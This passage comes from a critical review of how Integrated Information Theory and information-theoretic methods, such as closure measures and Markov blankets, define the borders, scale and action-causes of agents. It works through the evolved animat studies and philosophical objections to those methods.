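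Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, instead give the ordinary creature the lesser status of an "extrinsic entity", which exists for an observer but not for itself. They think the human body qualifies because it probably has more integrated information than most of the sets that overlap with it, as do the heart, the liver and the brain as a whole. The animat would not qualify, since its complete set of sensors, core and motors has exactly zero integrated information. The claim about bodies is a conjecture, and under the strong connectivity rule a human body would also score zero if it included a single part that received influence but never passed any back.

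### Exclusion

Many overlapping sets can have a φ_s above zero. In a three-element example in IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues find a φ_s of 0.04 for element a alone, 0.17 for a and B together, and 0.13 for all three elements. Any cut through the three-element set does some damage, so the set passes the test of integration. But under IIT's exclusion principle, only the one of several overlapping sets with the highest φ_s exists as an entity. In this example that is the pair aB, so the other two sets do not exist as entities.

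IIT calls a winning set a complex. To find all the complexes in a large network, we take the set with the highest score, discard every set that overlaps with it, and repeat the search among the rest. (If two overlapping sets tie, Marshall and colleagues discard both.) Marshall and colleagues apply this procedure to a network of eight noisy elements. Five of them, A to E, form a ring with strong links from each to the next. F has a strong connection to itself, and G and H have strong connections to each other. All the remaining links are weaker than these. The network divides into three complexes:

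| Complex | φ_s |
|---|---|
| F | 0.49 |
| A, B, C, D and E | 0.12 |
| G and H | 0.06 |

The ring shows how a border can settle at a particular size. If we start with A and add neighbouring elements one by one, the intrinsic information rises each time, but φ_s stays low for the first four elements because an open chain always has an end that we can cut off with little loss. Adding E closes the ring, so no such cut remains and φ_s jumps. Adding F, G or H creates a new weak point, so φ_s falls again.

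In the same example, the complex with the highest score is F, a single element that mostly influences itself. The 2014 version of IIT did not allow single-element complexes, because a single element has no parts to cut. Tononi and Boly expect the brain to contain one large complex surrounded by many tiny ones, which they describe as "ontological dust". Anyone who uses IIT to find agents therefore needs a further condition to exclude the tiny complexes. In *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, Albantakis defines an autonomous agent as an open system with "stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders" that can also perform actions caused partly from within. F does not meet this definition because, although its border might be stable, it does nothing to maintain it.

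### Local and global maxima

Work on autonomy often relies on a weaker condition than exclusion. Albantakis and colleagues count the animat's core as having a causal border because it is a local maximum, meaning that adding or removing any element would lower its Φ. To be conscious according to IIT, a set must be a global maximum, with a higher Φ than every set that shares any element with it, at every scale of description.

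In the detailed version of the animat, A, B and C consist of 43 small logic gates, which can form almost nine trillion sets. The study therefore could not rule out that some smaller group of gates has a higher Φ than the whole core, as Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a local maximum is enough for their subject, autonomy. The term can be confusing, because in 2014 Oizumi and colleagues used "local maximum" for the stronger condition that a set has a higher Φ than every set that overlaps it.

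Global maxima cannot overlap, so each element belongs to at most one entity. Local maxima can lie inside one another, as they do in the yeast network, so a single element can have several borders around it. Tononi and Boly's extrinsic entities add a third, looser condition, since they only have to be more integrated than most of the sets that overlap them. For borders alone, the local condition is the easiest to defend. It picks out sets that any small change would make less integrated, and it does not require us to decide that every other such set is unreal.

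### Can one bounded whole contain another?

Biologists treat both a human body and its trillions of cells as bounded living things, and they see no conflict in this. IIT's exclusion postulate rules out this kind of nesting, at least for anything that counts as an entity in its own right, so the postulate needs a strong argument.

The original argument for a border starts from experience. Tononi and Boly point out that a person's visual experience includes the left and right sides of a scene, but not the space behind the person's head. There is no second experience of the left side alone, and none that extends further. Someone who tries to imagine an experience with less or more in it just imagines a different experience that is equally definite. Since experience has one border, the physical system behind it must also have one.

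The weak point is the claim that there is no second experience. A person can tell that their own experience stops somewhere, but if a part of their brain had a smaller experience of its own, they would not expect to notice it, because it would not be part of theirs. Barrett and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to IIT, say that exclusion is the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection, though they consider it a reasonable assumption. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* argues that even if experiences cannot overlap, it does not clearly follow that a mechanism can contribute only one piece of integrated information.

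The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that none of IIT's axioms can fulfil the role the theory gives them. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne, "On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness"* summarises his case and prints two replies. Bayne takes exclusion to mean that consciousness is never vague, and notes that several philosophers reject this. He also thinks it conceivable that one organism could have several centres of consciousness. If that is conceivable, reflection alone cannot rule out overlapping experiences.

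Hedda Hassel Mørch replies that an axiom can be self-evident to introspection even if some philosophers reject it, since many of them reject it for other reasons, such as a general commitment to physicalism. People can also misjudge their own experience. She suggests that experiments could help show whose judgement is right, because confirming a physical prediction derived from an axiom supports that axiom. This is a good defence of the axiomatic method, but it supports exclusion less than it supports the other axioms. Introspection cannot detect an overlapping experience, and an experiment that relies on people's reports would have the same difficulty, since there may be no way to report a smaller experience inside someone's brain. Her defence also doesn't help people who want to use IIT to identify borders without accepting its claims about consciousness.

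In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues give another argument for exclusion, without mentioning experience. They propose that "what exists is what exists the most". They argue that if we say a set exists as one entity because its score is high, we have the same reason to deny this of overlapping sets with lower scores. But the second claim does not follow from the first. Height is a good reason to call something a mountain, but a lower peak on the same ridge can also be a mountain.

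Oizumi and colleagues offer a better argument, based on avoiding double counting of causes. Suppose that a neuron with a few strong synapses and many weak ones fires. We could say that the strong synapses caused it, or the strong ones plus some weak ones, or all of them plus some cosmic rays that hit the membrane. Such lists could go on forever, so we should pick one cause. Oizumi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole systems, and the animat study adds that each small element can contribute its causal power to only one conscious entity.

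This argument fits poorly with the rest of IIT. Composition already allows A, C and the pair AC to count as separate mechanisms in the animat's core, although they overlap. Oizumi and colleagues justify this by saying that single elements and combinations can have different causal roles. Cells and bodies also have different causal roles. For example, a white blood cell can swallow a bacterium while the person walks. A defender of exclusion could answer that the mechanisms all belong to one entity, whereas a cell and a body would be two entities sharing the same causal power. But that answer assumes that causal power can belong to only one entity, which is the point in dispute.

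Exclusion gives IIT an answer to the puzzle of whether a nation could be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2014 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Its inhabitants exchange huge amounts of information, and the country monitors itself and responds to its surroundings. He argued that we would accept these things as evidence of consciousness in a strange enough alien. One reply is to deny that a conscious being can contain other conscious beings. François Kammerer defended a restricted version of this idea in 2015, and exclusion is a strong version of it. As long as a citizen's brain is more integrated than the country, IIT implies that the citizen is conscious and the country is not.

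If faster communication made a country more integrated than any of the brains in it, exclusion would make the country the conscious entity. Its citizens would stop being conscious, even if every neuron in their heads worked as before and they kept talking about their experiences. Supporters of IIT can reply that no real country comes close to this, which is probably true, but the implication is still strange.

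The same problem arises for borders. In the three-element example, the pair aB scores 0.17 and the full set scores 0.13. If we strengthened the third element's links until the full set reached 0.18, without changing what a and B do to each other, the pair would stop being an entity. IIT is supposed to define an entity by its causal power over itself, yet under exclusion an entity's existence also depends on how well its surroundings are connected. One might accept this in a theory of consciousness because exclusion yields one definite experience, but it has no such benefit in a theory of agents. Requiring only a local maximum avoids the problem unless the two sets differ by a single element, because only then is the pair's score compared with the full set's.

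The pair and the full set differ by only one element, so in this example the pair would lose its border under the local condition too. But a body differs from any one of its cells by a vast number of elements, so under the local condition a higher score for the body would not remove the cell's border.

IIT allows one kind of nesting. Tononi and Boly say that the units of a complex can consist of smaller units. Such a unit has to be more integrated than any combination of its own constituents, but it need not be more integrated than the larger system it belongs to. A cell could be part of a larger complex, but from the perspective of that complex, it would have only two possible states and no internal structure, and it would not be an entity in its own right.

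## IIT's account of an agent's scale and the causes of its actions

We can divide the same piece of matter into elements of different sizes, as when we describe a brain as a collection of neurons or as a far larger collection of molecules. In IIT, a system's score depends on the elements we use to describe it, so the theory needs a way to choose their scale. Albantakis and colleagues designed their 2020 animat study to show that an agent can be more integrated at a larger scale than at a smaller one, and that an action can have a cause at the larger scale that it lacks at the smaller one.

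### An animat made of 72 small elements

The animat is the block-catcher from the earlier sections. Simulated evolution produced its seven-element network. Albantakis and colleagues then built a more detailed version by replacing each of the three core elements and the two motors with a circuit of 10 to 17 simple logic gates that does the same job, leaving the two sensors unchanged. The detailed animat has 72 small elements, and 43 of them make up the core.

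A signal takes four small updates to pass through a circuit, which make up one large update. The block falls one unit per large update, and the sensors hold their readings for all four small ones. A loop inside each motor circuit keeps the motor off in between, so the animat can move only once per large update. As a result, the 72-element animat behaves exactly as the seven-element one would.

Albantakis and colleagues treat each circuit as a black box, a group of small elements that counts as one larger element. The state of a black box is the state of its output gate at the end of a large update. They ignore the states of the other gates and what happens during the updates in between. As a result, many different small-scale states correspond to the same large-scale state.

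Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, set out rules for grouping elements into black boxes. A black box must have at least one input, one output and two possible states. Every element inside it must contribute to the output, and no element may belong to two boxes. If boxes could overlap, a modeller could regroup the parts of any open physical system until it seemed to carry out any computation.

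The gates inside a box are hidden for most purposes, but not when we test whether the system is integrated. In the 2018 method, every cut runs between small elements, even when we are scoring larger ones. This stops a modeller from creating integration just by grouping elements. Suppose a single weak link joins two halves of a network. If cuts could run only between boxes, a modeller could put both ends of the link in the same box, where no cut would reach it, and the network would look much more unified than it is.

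### Why the same cut does more damage at the larger scale

The animat's core has a Φ of 0.032 when analyzed as 43 gates and 0.213, almost seven times as much, when analyzed as three black boxes. Both figures come from the same cut, which severs a single link inside box B between an input gate and an AND gate in the next layer.

As a set of gates, the core has 55 mechanisms, made up of all 43 gates and 12 combinations of them. The cut affects only the two gates at the ends of the severed link. As a set of boxes, the core has five mechanisms, but they constrain one another more strongly (the average φ is 0.27, against 0.16 for the gates). The severed link is part of the route by which A and C influence B, so cutting it changes the effects of A and the causes of two pairs of elements.

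Marshall and colleagues give a simpler example, in which both scales have the same number of mechanisms, and these are equally strong. Three exclusive-or gates each receive signals from the other two, and every signal passes through a copying gate that delays it by one step. All nine gates are off. At the small scale, a copying gate has no effect on its own, because the exclusive-or gate it feeds is equally likely to turn on or stay off, depending on its other input. Two copying gates that feed the same exclusive-or gate together determine its next state, but they have no joint cause, because each one's previous input can be inferred from its own state alone. Only the three exclusive-or gates are mechanisms, each with a φ of 0.5.

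If we put each exclusive-or gate in a box with the two copying gates that feed it, there are again three mechanisms with a φ of 0.5, but now they are pairs of boxes, and each pair constrains the whole system. A cut at this larger scale damages all three mechanisms, whereas a cut at the small scale can damage only one. Φ rises from 0.25 at the small scale to 1.875 at the larger one.

The animat's border stays around the same 43 gates at both scales, but the degree of integration changes, and Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the core is more autonomous as three boxes than as 43 gates. This wording is strange, since the boxes and the gates are the same object. A safer claim would be that describing the core as boxes shows how much its parts depend on one another over four small steps, which describing single steps does not.

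The figure of 0.032 also comes from an incomplete search, because the software could not test every cut through 43 elements. Albantakis and colleagues instead found the weakest cut within each box and took the lowest result. They argue that cuts between boxes do more damage, because each output gate feeds many others. They compared only two scales and acknowledge that an intermediate scale might score higher than either.

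### Averaging instead of black-boxing

An older method, coarse-graining, averages over the small elements. Suppose three elements copy the same signal, and each is right 90% of the time. If we treat them as one element that takes the state of the majority, it is right 97.2% of the time. The larger element is less noisy than any of its parts, so its present state better predicts its next one.

Erik Hoel and colleagues used this method in 2013 and 2016 to show that a larger scale can score higher than a smaller one. Marshall and colleagues explain that this can happen when the small elements are noisy, or when several different earlier states lead to the same later state. Averaging works best for elements that are roughly alike. A neuron's molecules do many different jobs, so a black box describes a neuron better than averaging would. The animat's gates have no noise to average out, so its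 higher score must come from the way they connect.

### Finding a system's own scale

If a larger scale can score higher, we need a rule for which scale counts. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues extend the exclusion principle to this choice. On their account, the system exists at the scale that gives it the highest φ_s, out of every way of dividing the system into elements and time into steps. For a brain, the candidates range from whole regions down to atoms or anything smaller, and from minutes down to microseconds.

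Without exclusion, one system can have several good scales. Marshall and colleagues studied a network of 55 NOR gates that form more complicated gates when grouped. They found three local maxima, meaning descriptions that score higher than any description one small step away. Such a step adds or removes one small element, moves one to another group, or changes the length of a large update by one.

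| Elements | Number | Small steps per update | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| AND and OR boxes | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
| Majority boxes | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

The middle scale scores lower than the other two, but it is still a peak because the groupings around it score zero. In most of these groupings, no single length of time lets every element affect another.

Marshall and colleagues also searched the model of fission yeast cell division, trying 124,176 ways of grouping its eight connected proteins over two, three or four steps. Only about 0.22% of these groupings had any integration in a given state. The original description in terms of single proteins and four larger-scale descriptions were local maxima in all eight states they analysed. All five put the border around the same eight proteins, so a border can stay the same when the scale of description inside it changes.

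In *Intrinsic units* (2026), first circulated in 2024, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues revise the rules for grouping elements into larger ones. They object that the 2018 method tested whether the whole system was integrated but not whether the larger elements were. They also think it was inconsistent to cut through a larger element while claiming that the system consists of such elements. Under the new rule, a group counts as one element only if it is integrated and scores higher than any valid system made from its parts.

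They illustrate this with four noisy elements in a square, where each element strongly influences its horizontal neighbour. Grouping the elements vertically gives two large elements with strong links between them. But without vertical links, the two elements in each pair don't affect each other. Each pair then scores 0, against 0.024 for a single element, so the grouping is not allowed. A very weak vertical link raises the pair's score to only 0.005, which is still too low. The pair becomes a valid element only when the link is much stronger.

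This rule is an improvement because it stops unrelated parts from counting as one entity. But it also seems to disqualify the animat's black boxes. Signals run through the circuits of A, B and C in largely one direction, from inputs to output, and a set with one-way wiring has a score of zero. The boxes in the exclusive-or example have the same problem. Marshall and colleagues have other examples in which larger elements score higher, and these still support the general claim. The animat no longer supports it under the current rules, and a neuron would need feedback among its own parts to count as one element.

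The result also depends on the formula. Mayner and colleagues reanalysed two noisy elements, each of which tends to turn on only if both were on before. With a 5% chance of error, the 2023 formula gives a higher score to the pair treated as one large element than to the two separate elements. The 2026 formula, which also requires a system to leave its next state partly open, reverses this ranking, and the large element scores higher only if the chance of error is above 9.6%. Under the 2026 formula, the animat's core scores zero at both scales.

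Even with a settled formula, an exhaustive search would be infeasible for most systems. For a group of n two-state elements over τ steps, there are 2^(2^(nτ)) − 2 ways to assign two states to the group. Two elements over one step give 14 possibilities, and two elements over two steps give 65,534. For the smallest circuit in the animat, with ten gates and four steps, the number has about 331 billion digits. Marshall and colleagues reduce the search by building large elements out of medium-sized ones, which rules out most assignments. Outside IIT, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees that the scale must be a fact about the system itself, but calls the right criterion an open question and lists integrated information as one of three candidates.

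### What caused the animat to move left?

The measures so far concern what a present state could have come from and could lead to. To explain an action, we need to know which of the things that happened just before it brought it about. In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis and colleagues adapt IIT's mathematics to this question. The actual cause of an event is the part of the previous state that the event irreducibly points back to. Its strength is

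α(x) = max over z { min over ψ { log₂[π(z | x) ÷ π_ψ(z | x)] } }

Here x is the event and z is any part of the actual previous state. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for φ. Unlike φ, α requires a record of what happened, which an outside observer has but the system itself does not. If a candidate cause and a smaller part of it have the same strength, the smaller part is the cause.

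According to Albantakis and colleagues, an event can have only one actual cause. Suppose that lightning strikes a forest just as someone drops a match, and either alone would have started a fire. Most accounts of causation say that both caused it. On their account, the lightning and the match each had the fire as an effect, but the fire had only one of them as its cause, and nothing determines which. It seems more natural to say that the fire had two causes, and allowing this would do no obvious harm.

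The strength of a cause also depends on what we treat as fixed. Suppose a motion needs three votes out of four, and A, B and C vote for it while D votes against. The three votes in favour are the actual cause of its passing, with a strength of log₂(2/5 ÷ 1/8) ≈ 1.68 bits. If we know D always votes no and treat that vote as a background condition, the strength rises to log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. Albantakis and colleagues present this as an advantage, since each vote in favour matters more when D is certain to refuse. The causes of an agent's action can therefore look stronger or weaker depending on which elements the modeller includes in the analysis.

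The animat moves left when motor 1 is on and motor 2 is off. At the small scale, the output of each motor is an AND gate, so the strengths are the familiar ones for such a gate when it is on and when it is off. Albantakis and colleagues compare the causes one small step earlier with those one large step earlier:

| Event | Small-scale cause | α | Large-scale cause | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor 1 on | Both inputs to its gate on | 2.0 | Sensor 1 off, A off, C on | 1.30 |
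| Motor 2 off | One input to its gate off | 0.415 | A off | 0.25 |
| Both together | None | 0 | Sensor 1 off, A off, C on | 0.35 |

At the small scale, the two motor gates share no inputs. Their joint state therefore gives no information about the previous step beyond what their separate states give, and the joint event has no cause of its own. At the large scale, both motors depend on some of the same elements. The joint event makes the earlier state of sensor 1, A and C about 27% more probable than its two parts do separately, which corresponds to 0.35 bits. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the small scale explains why motor 1 was on and why motor 2 was off, but not why the animat moved left.

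The calculation is sound, but the comparison favours the larger scale because each step at that scale lasts four times as long. The two motor gates share no inputs one small step back, but some gates four small steps back influence both. *What Caused What?* notes that the method could in principle use transition probabilities across several steps, though it would then ignore what happened in between. A reductionist could use such probabilities to look for a joint cause among the small elements four steps back, and would probably find one. Under IIT, this would already be a large-scale description, since it groups time steps together. But finding such a cause would show only that some causes take more than one step to appear, not that they belong to larger elements.

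### Tracing causes back in time

When someone raises an arm, the immediate cause is a motor neuron firing in the spinal cord, but we usually want to know about earlier causes, such as what happened in the brain or what the person saw. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, extend the method to these earlier causes. They find the actual causes of the motors' states, then the actual causes of the states of all the elements in those causes, and so on. The search stops when only sensors remain, or after 15 steps. The α of each cause is divided equally among its elements.

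Juel and colleagues wanted to know whether harder tasks lead to animats whose actions come more from within. They evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Catch | Avoid | Sensors | Populations reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Size 1 | Size 3 | 2 | 49 |
| One sensor | Size 1 | Size 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Hard task | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 |

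Causal chains were longer, more varied and stronger in total in the two harder conditions than in the baseline. This fits these animats' greater need for memory, since they have to combine readings from more steps. But internal elements caused a larger share of the actions only in the one-sensor animats; in the hard task, the sensors' contribution increased as well. The one-sensor results come mainly from the 11 successful populations. Selecting these populations affected every measure of the chains, so it may explain part of the difference.

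These differences would have been hard to see from the wiring alone, because the density of connections to the motors was about the same in all three conditions even though the strengths of the causes differed. The analysis can also identify different causes for the same action by one animat. In one trial, an animat moved right at steps 15 and 32. One of its sensors connects directly to both motors, but it was part of the cause only of the second move.

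The same calculation applies to the other animat's move to the left. The move's three large-scale causes have a total strength of 1.90 bits. Dividing each cause's strength equally among its elements assigns 1.35 bits to A and C together and 0.55 bits to the sensor. By this measure, about 71% of the action came from inside the core. This figure is only a rough guide, because an equal split gives the sensor the same share whether it contributed most of a cause's strength or very little.

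Albantakis and colleagues traced the same move back through the small gates to the start of the trial. The total strength peaked every four small steps, when the trace reached the output gates of A, B and C. Each of these gates feeds many others, so it contributes to the causes of many later events. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that such peaks could help researchers find the right scale without trying every grouping. But this also supports the reductionist's case, since analyzing the small gates alone revealed the larger pattern. The researchers also designed the circuits with these bottlenecks, so we do not yet know whether the method would work on a system whose structure is unknown.

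Juel and colleagues leave open whether a cause of an event's cause is always a cause of the event. A standard counterexample is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the survival. A long causal chain may therefore include events that did not help bring about the action. They also took the animat's border as given, but suggest using IIT to find the border first and then asking which causes came from inside it.

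### Does the larger scale do any causal work?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that causes at a larger scale are redundant if the small parts already determine everything that happens. In the animat, the gates and sensors at one step determine every gate at the next, including the gates that move it, so they are enough to cause the move to the left. If the state of the larger element A also causes the move, the move has two sufficient causes, like a death when two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment. That can happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe that it happens with every action. So either the state of A is just the states of the gates, or it doesn't cause the move.

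Albantakis and colleagues reply that this confuses causation with prediction. They agree that someone who knows all the gates can predict every move, but deny that this person therefore knows what caused what. Marshall and colleagues add that an element can be necessary as a part without having causal power of its own. In their exclusive-or network, a single copying gate makes no difference to what happens next, but without the copying gates the larger mechanisms would not exist.

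Albantakis and colleagues are right that prediction is not enough for a causal explanation. A list of every state of the 72 elements would not show that sensor 1 mattered to the move and sensor 2 did not. But a reductionist can also ask what caused what among the gates, and Albantakis and colleagues do this themselves when they trace the move back through the circuits. Their reply works against someone who thinks a complete record of the gates is already a causal explanation, but Kim's argument does not depend on that assumption.

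Kim can also easily accept the larger causes when they come from black-boxing. A is off when its output gate is off at a particular moment, so the large-scale cause of moving left is the state of one sensor and two gates four small time steps earlier. This is the same cause found among the small parts, described at a larger scale, and not a second, redundant one. Coarse-graining is harder to reconcile with Kim's view, because the state of a majority is not the state of any one element, though it depends entirely on those elements' states.

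The animat does show that the smallest scale need not have the highest score on a reasonable measure of causal power. Marshall and colleagues say that this refutes reductionism only to the extent that IIT's measure captures what causal power is. A reductionist who rejects the measure can therefore reject the conclusion. IIT's exclusion principle and Kim's argument both rest on an objection to counting causes twice, but Kim uses it to favour the small parts, while IIT uses it to favour whichever scale scores highest. If causes at several scales can be different descriptions of the same events, we don't have to choose between these positions.

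Albantakis and colleagues think that free will, too, requires a non-reductionist account of causes. Mayner and colleagues connect it to their revised formula. In their view, a system has real alternatives to the extent that it leaves its next state open, and it makes a real decision to the extent that it favours one of them. The animat would have no free will by this standard, because its gates are deterministic. A single noisy element that usually stays in its present state would have some. Nobody would say that such an element decides anything, so these two conditions cannot be enough for free will, even if both are necessary.

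## Borders drawn from statistical independence

Every IIT calculation so far has started from a full set of transition probabilities, which nobody has for a real cell or a forest. Biologists more often have recordings, such as the tracks of swimming cells or yearly counts of several species. A second family of methods looks for borders in recordings alone, by testing which variables still depend on one another once we know the values of the rest.

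The best argument for these methods is that they work where interventions are impossible or would destroy the system being studied. An ecologist cannot set the population of every species in a lake to every possible value. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to another planet who know almost nothing about the local life but want to identify its individuals. They would have no model to calculate with, but they could take measurements. A recording also shows the states that a system reaches in its normal surroundings, whereas IIT gives equal weight to every possible state, including those that may never occur.

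### Closure and autonomy

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, asked how far a system S, rather than its environment E, determines its own next state. Their measures use mutual information. I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y, and I(X; Y | Z) is the reduction for someone who already knows Z. They proposed two measures of autonomy:

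A* = I(S_t; S_t+1)

A_m = I(S_t; S_t+1 | the last m states of E)

A* is everything that the system's present state reveals about its next one. A_m leaves out whatever the environment's recent history already reveals. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, sets beside them a measure of the flow of information from environment to system, which Bertschinger and Olbrich also proposed:

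J = I(E_t; S_t+1 | S_t)

A system is informationally closed if J is zero, meaning that the environment provides no information about the system's next state beyond what is already in the system's present state.

Suppose S and E are single elements that can be on or off, and each is equally likely to start in either state. The measures then give these values, in bits, after the first step:

| Next state of S | Next state of E | A* | A₁ | J |
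|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as S | Coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same as E | Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On if exactly one of S and E is on | Coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as E | Same as E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as S | Same as S | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the values we would want. In the third, S and E jointly determine the next state, so it should not be attributed entirely to either one. The last two rows have identical values, although E controls S in one and S controls E in the other. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A_m when the system cannot influence its environment and A* when it controls its environment completely. This gives the right answer in both rows, but only if we already know which element controls the other.

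The fourth row also shows that a system can be informationally closed even when its environment determines everything it does. S matches E so well that E's effect on S can be predicted from S's own state. The difference A* − A_m, called non-trivial information closure, measures this kind of match.

In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) calculated a version of this difference for 105 *Tetrahymena*, single-celled swimmers filmed in chambers less than a millimetre wide. They treated the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as each cell's environment. In the middle of their life cycle, 27% of the cells shared information with their neighbours but had a difference indistinguishable from zero. Ikegami and colleagues call these cells information-closed and interpret them as having become individuals within the group.

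This reading is hard to accept. By their own algebra, when the difference is zero, J equals all the information that the neighbours carry about a cell's next state. Unless that information is zero, the cell is open by the original definition. Ikegami and colleagues do show that one can calculate these quantities without intervening on the cells, but they assumed from the start that each cell was the unit.

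Bertschinger's measures have the same limitation because they score a border that somebody has already drawn. In a working paper on these measures, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues admit that their results call this "seemingly innocent" division into question.

### Individuals that predict themselves

Krakauer and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the autonomy measures, use similar quantities to compare borders. They think of an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and they distinguish three forms of individuality. They measure the organismal form with I(S_t; S_t+1), which is A*, and the colonial form with I(S_t; S_t+1 | E_t), which is A₁. In the driven form, most of the pattern comes from the environment.

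*A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains how this becomes a search over the 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. The animat has seven elements, so it has 126 possible divisions. The better a system's present state predicts its future, the higher its degree of individuality.

Individuality can therefore be a matter of degree, and one individual can contain another. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of organelles, which are individuals inside cells that are also individuals. They also point out that blood cells act more independently than neurons. An ant colony can qualify as an individual even though most of its workers never reproduce. This view fits biology much better than IIT's exclusion principle does.

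A method that allows many individuals still needs a rule for rejecting bad candidates. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes the border as a peak. The system must predict its own future better than any of its parts can, and adding anything to it must make the prediction worse. This is close to IIT's local maximum, but the peak depends on the method of scoring predictions. Adding a variable can never reduce the number of bits a set carries into its future, so by that measure the largest set would always score at least as high as any other.

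One solution is to divide by the set's total uncertainty. A switch that keeps its state then scores 1 bit out of 1, and adding a coin flipped at every step lowers the score to 1 out of 2. Two unrelated switches score 2 out of 2, no better than either switch alone, so the pair fails the peak rule. Two elements that copy each other, starting from independent random states, also score 2 out of 2, but neither element's current state predicts its own next state, so the pair passes. In cases this simple, prediction and IIT's cuts give the same groupings.

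### Markov blankets

Suppose Ann whispers a message to Bob, who whispers it to Carol. Knowing what Ann said helps us guess what Carol heard, but not if we already know what Bob said. We say that Bob screens Ann from Carol. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is the smallest set of other variables that screens it from all the rest. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) traces the idea to Judea Pearl, who treated it as a property of a probability model, with no physical meaning.

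Friston uses blankets to mark off physical things. He divides the blanket into sensory states s, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states a, through which the inside affects the outside. If μ stands for the internal states and η for the external ones, the condition is

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) × p(η | s, a)

According to Friston's free energy principle, we can describe the inside of a suitable system with a blanket as if it were making inferences about the outside. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising the sensory states are under some model of what causes them, and the internal states behave as if they were keeping it low. Besides a blanket, the system needs a stable long-run distribution over its states, and for any given state of the blanket, its average internal state must correspond smoothly to the average external state.

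One difficulty is that Pearl's definition supplies a blanket for any set we choose. In a model of a candle flame, the left half of the flame has a blanket, and so does the flame together with some of the surrounding air. Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that the literature on the free energy principle treats this modelling device as a physical boundary. Pearson (2026) explains in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* that they distinguish two kinds of blanket. Pearl's is a pattern of independence in a probability distribution, while Friston's also restricts how influence flows, so finding a Pearl blanket does not establish that there is a Friston blanket.

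Raja and colleagues called a similar move the "Markov blanket trick" in 2021. They argued that anyone who imposes a blanket can then redescribe any dynamics as inference. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, likewise point out that even a simple feedback device can count as making inferences with a model that belongs to the observer, not the device.

Defenders have several replies. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as its blanket, but keeps the mathematics separate from the physical interpretation and says that its derivations do not need Friston's reading. This separation is careful, but it concedes most of what Bruineberg and colleagues wanted. Friston has answered complaints about testing by saying that the principle is mathematics, so falsifiability is not its goal. That protects the principle from refutation, but it also means that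 we cannot use the principle alone to determine where a bacterium ends.

Another reply is that blankets need only be approximate. The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* argues that all real boundaries leak, and proposes accepting a blanket if the inside and outside share little information once we know the blanket's state. The animat shows why some leakage must be allowed. All influence between its core and the world passes through its sensors and motors, which Albantakis accepts as a Markov blanket in the traditional sense, though not in Friston's, because the animat does not organize itself. But the core combines readings from several steps, so it can carry information about a falling block even when both sensors are off. An agent with a memory will often fail a test based only on the blanket's present state.

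Pearson tested the condition on a simulated chemical reaction in which spots grow, divide, compete and die. Chemicals spread only between neighbouring points, so on Friston's account the spots should have blankets. Pearson compared the concentration inside each spot with that in a ring just outside it, using 96,315 observations, and measured how far the two still depended on each other given various facts about the spot's edge:

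| What we already know | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

A nat is about 1.44 bits. A true blanket would reduce the dependence between the two sides to zero, but knowing the flow increases the dependence, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If we know the difference between two numbers, we can work out either one from the other.

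A thicker blanket works. If we know the concentrations in a band about as wide as the spot's radius, the concentrations inside the spot add almost no information about those beyond the band. But Pearson also drew disks of the same size in the gaps between spots, and a somewhat thinner band screened those just as well. This screening comes from diffusion and does not distinguish a spot from a gap. Pearson used one chemical model, averages instead of full states, and single moments instead of histories, so other variables might do better. Still, a method for finding borders should detect something at the edge of a spot that it does not detect everywhere else.

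### The same recording from different systems

All these methods are open to IIT's objection that recordings cannot distinguish a system's control over itself from its surroundings' control over it. Bertschinger and colleagues recognized this ambiguity in 2008 for cases where a system and its surroundings influence each other, and Albantakis argues that interventions can remove it.

The two elements S and E are enough to show the problem. Suppose they start each run in the same state, with both on in half the runs and both off in the other half. Under each of the four wirings below, they stay as they began, so the recordings are identical. Now take a run in which both are on and switch S off by hand:

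| Wiring | Next state of S | Next state of E | Border under the 2023 version of IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| S copies E; E keeps its state | On | On | Around E |
| S keeps its state; E copies S | Off | Off | Around S |
| Each copies the other | On | Off | Around the pair |
| Each keeps its own state | Off | On | Around each separately |

These four wirings produce the same probabilities, so no calculation based on the recordings can distinguish them, whether it measures closure, prediction or screening, but a single intervention can.

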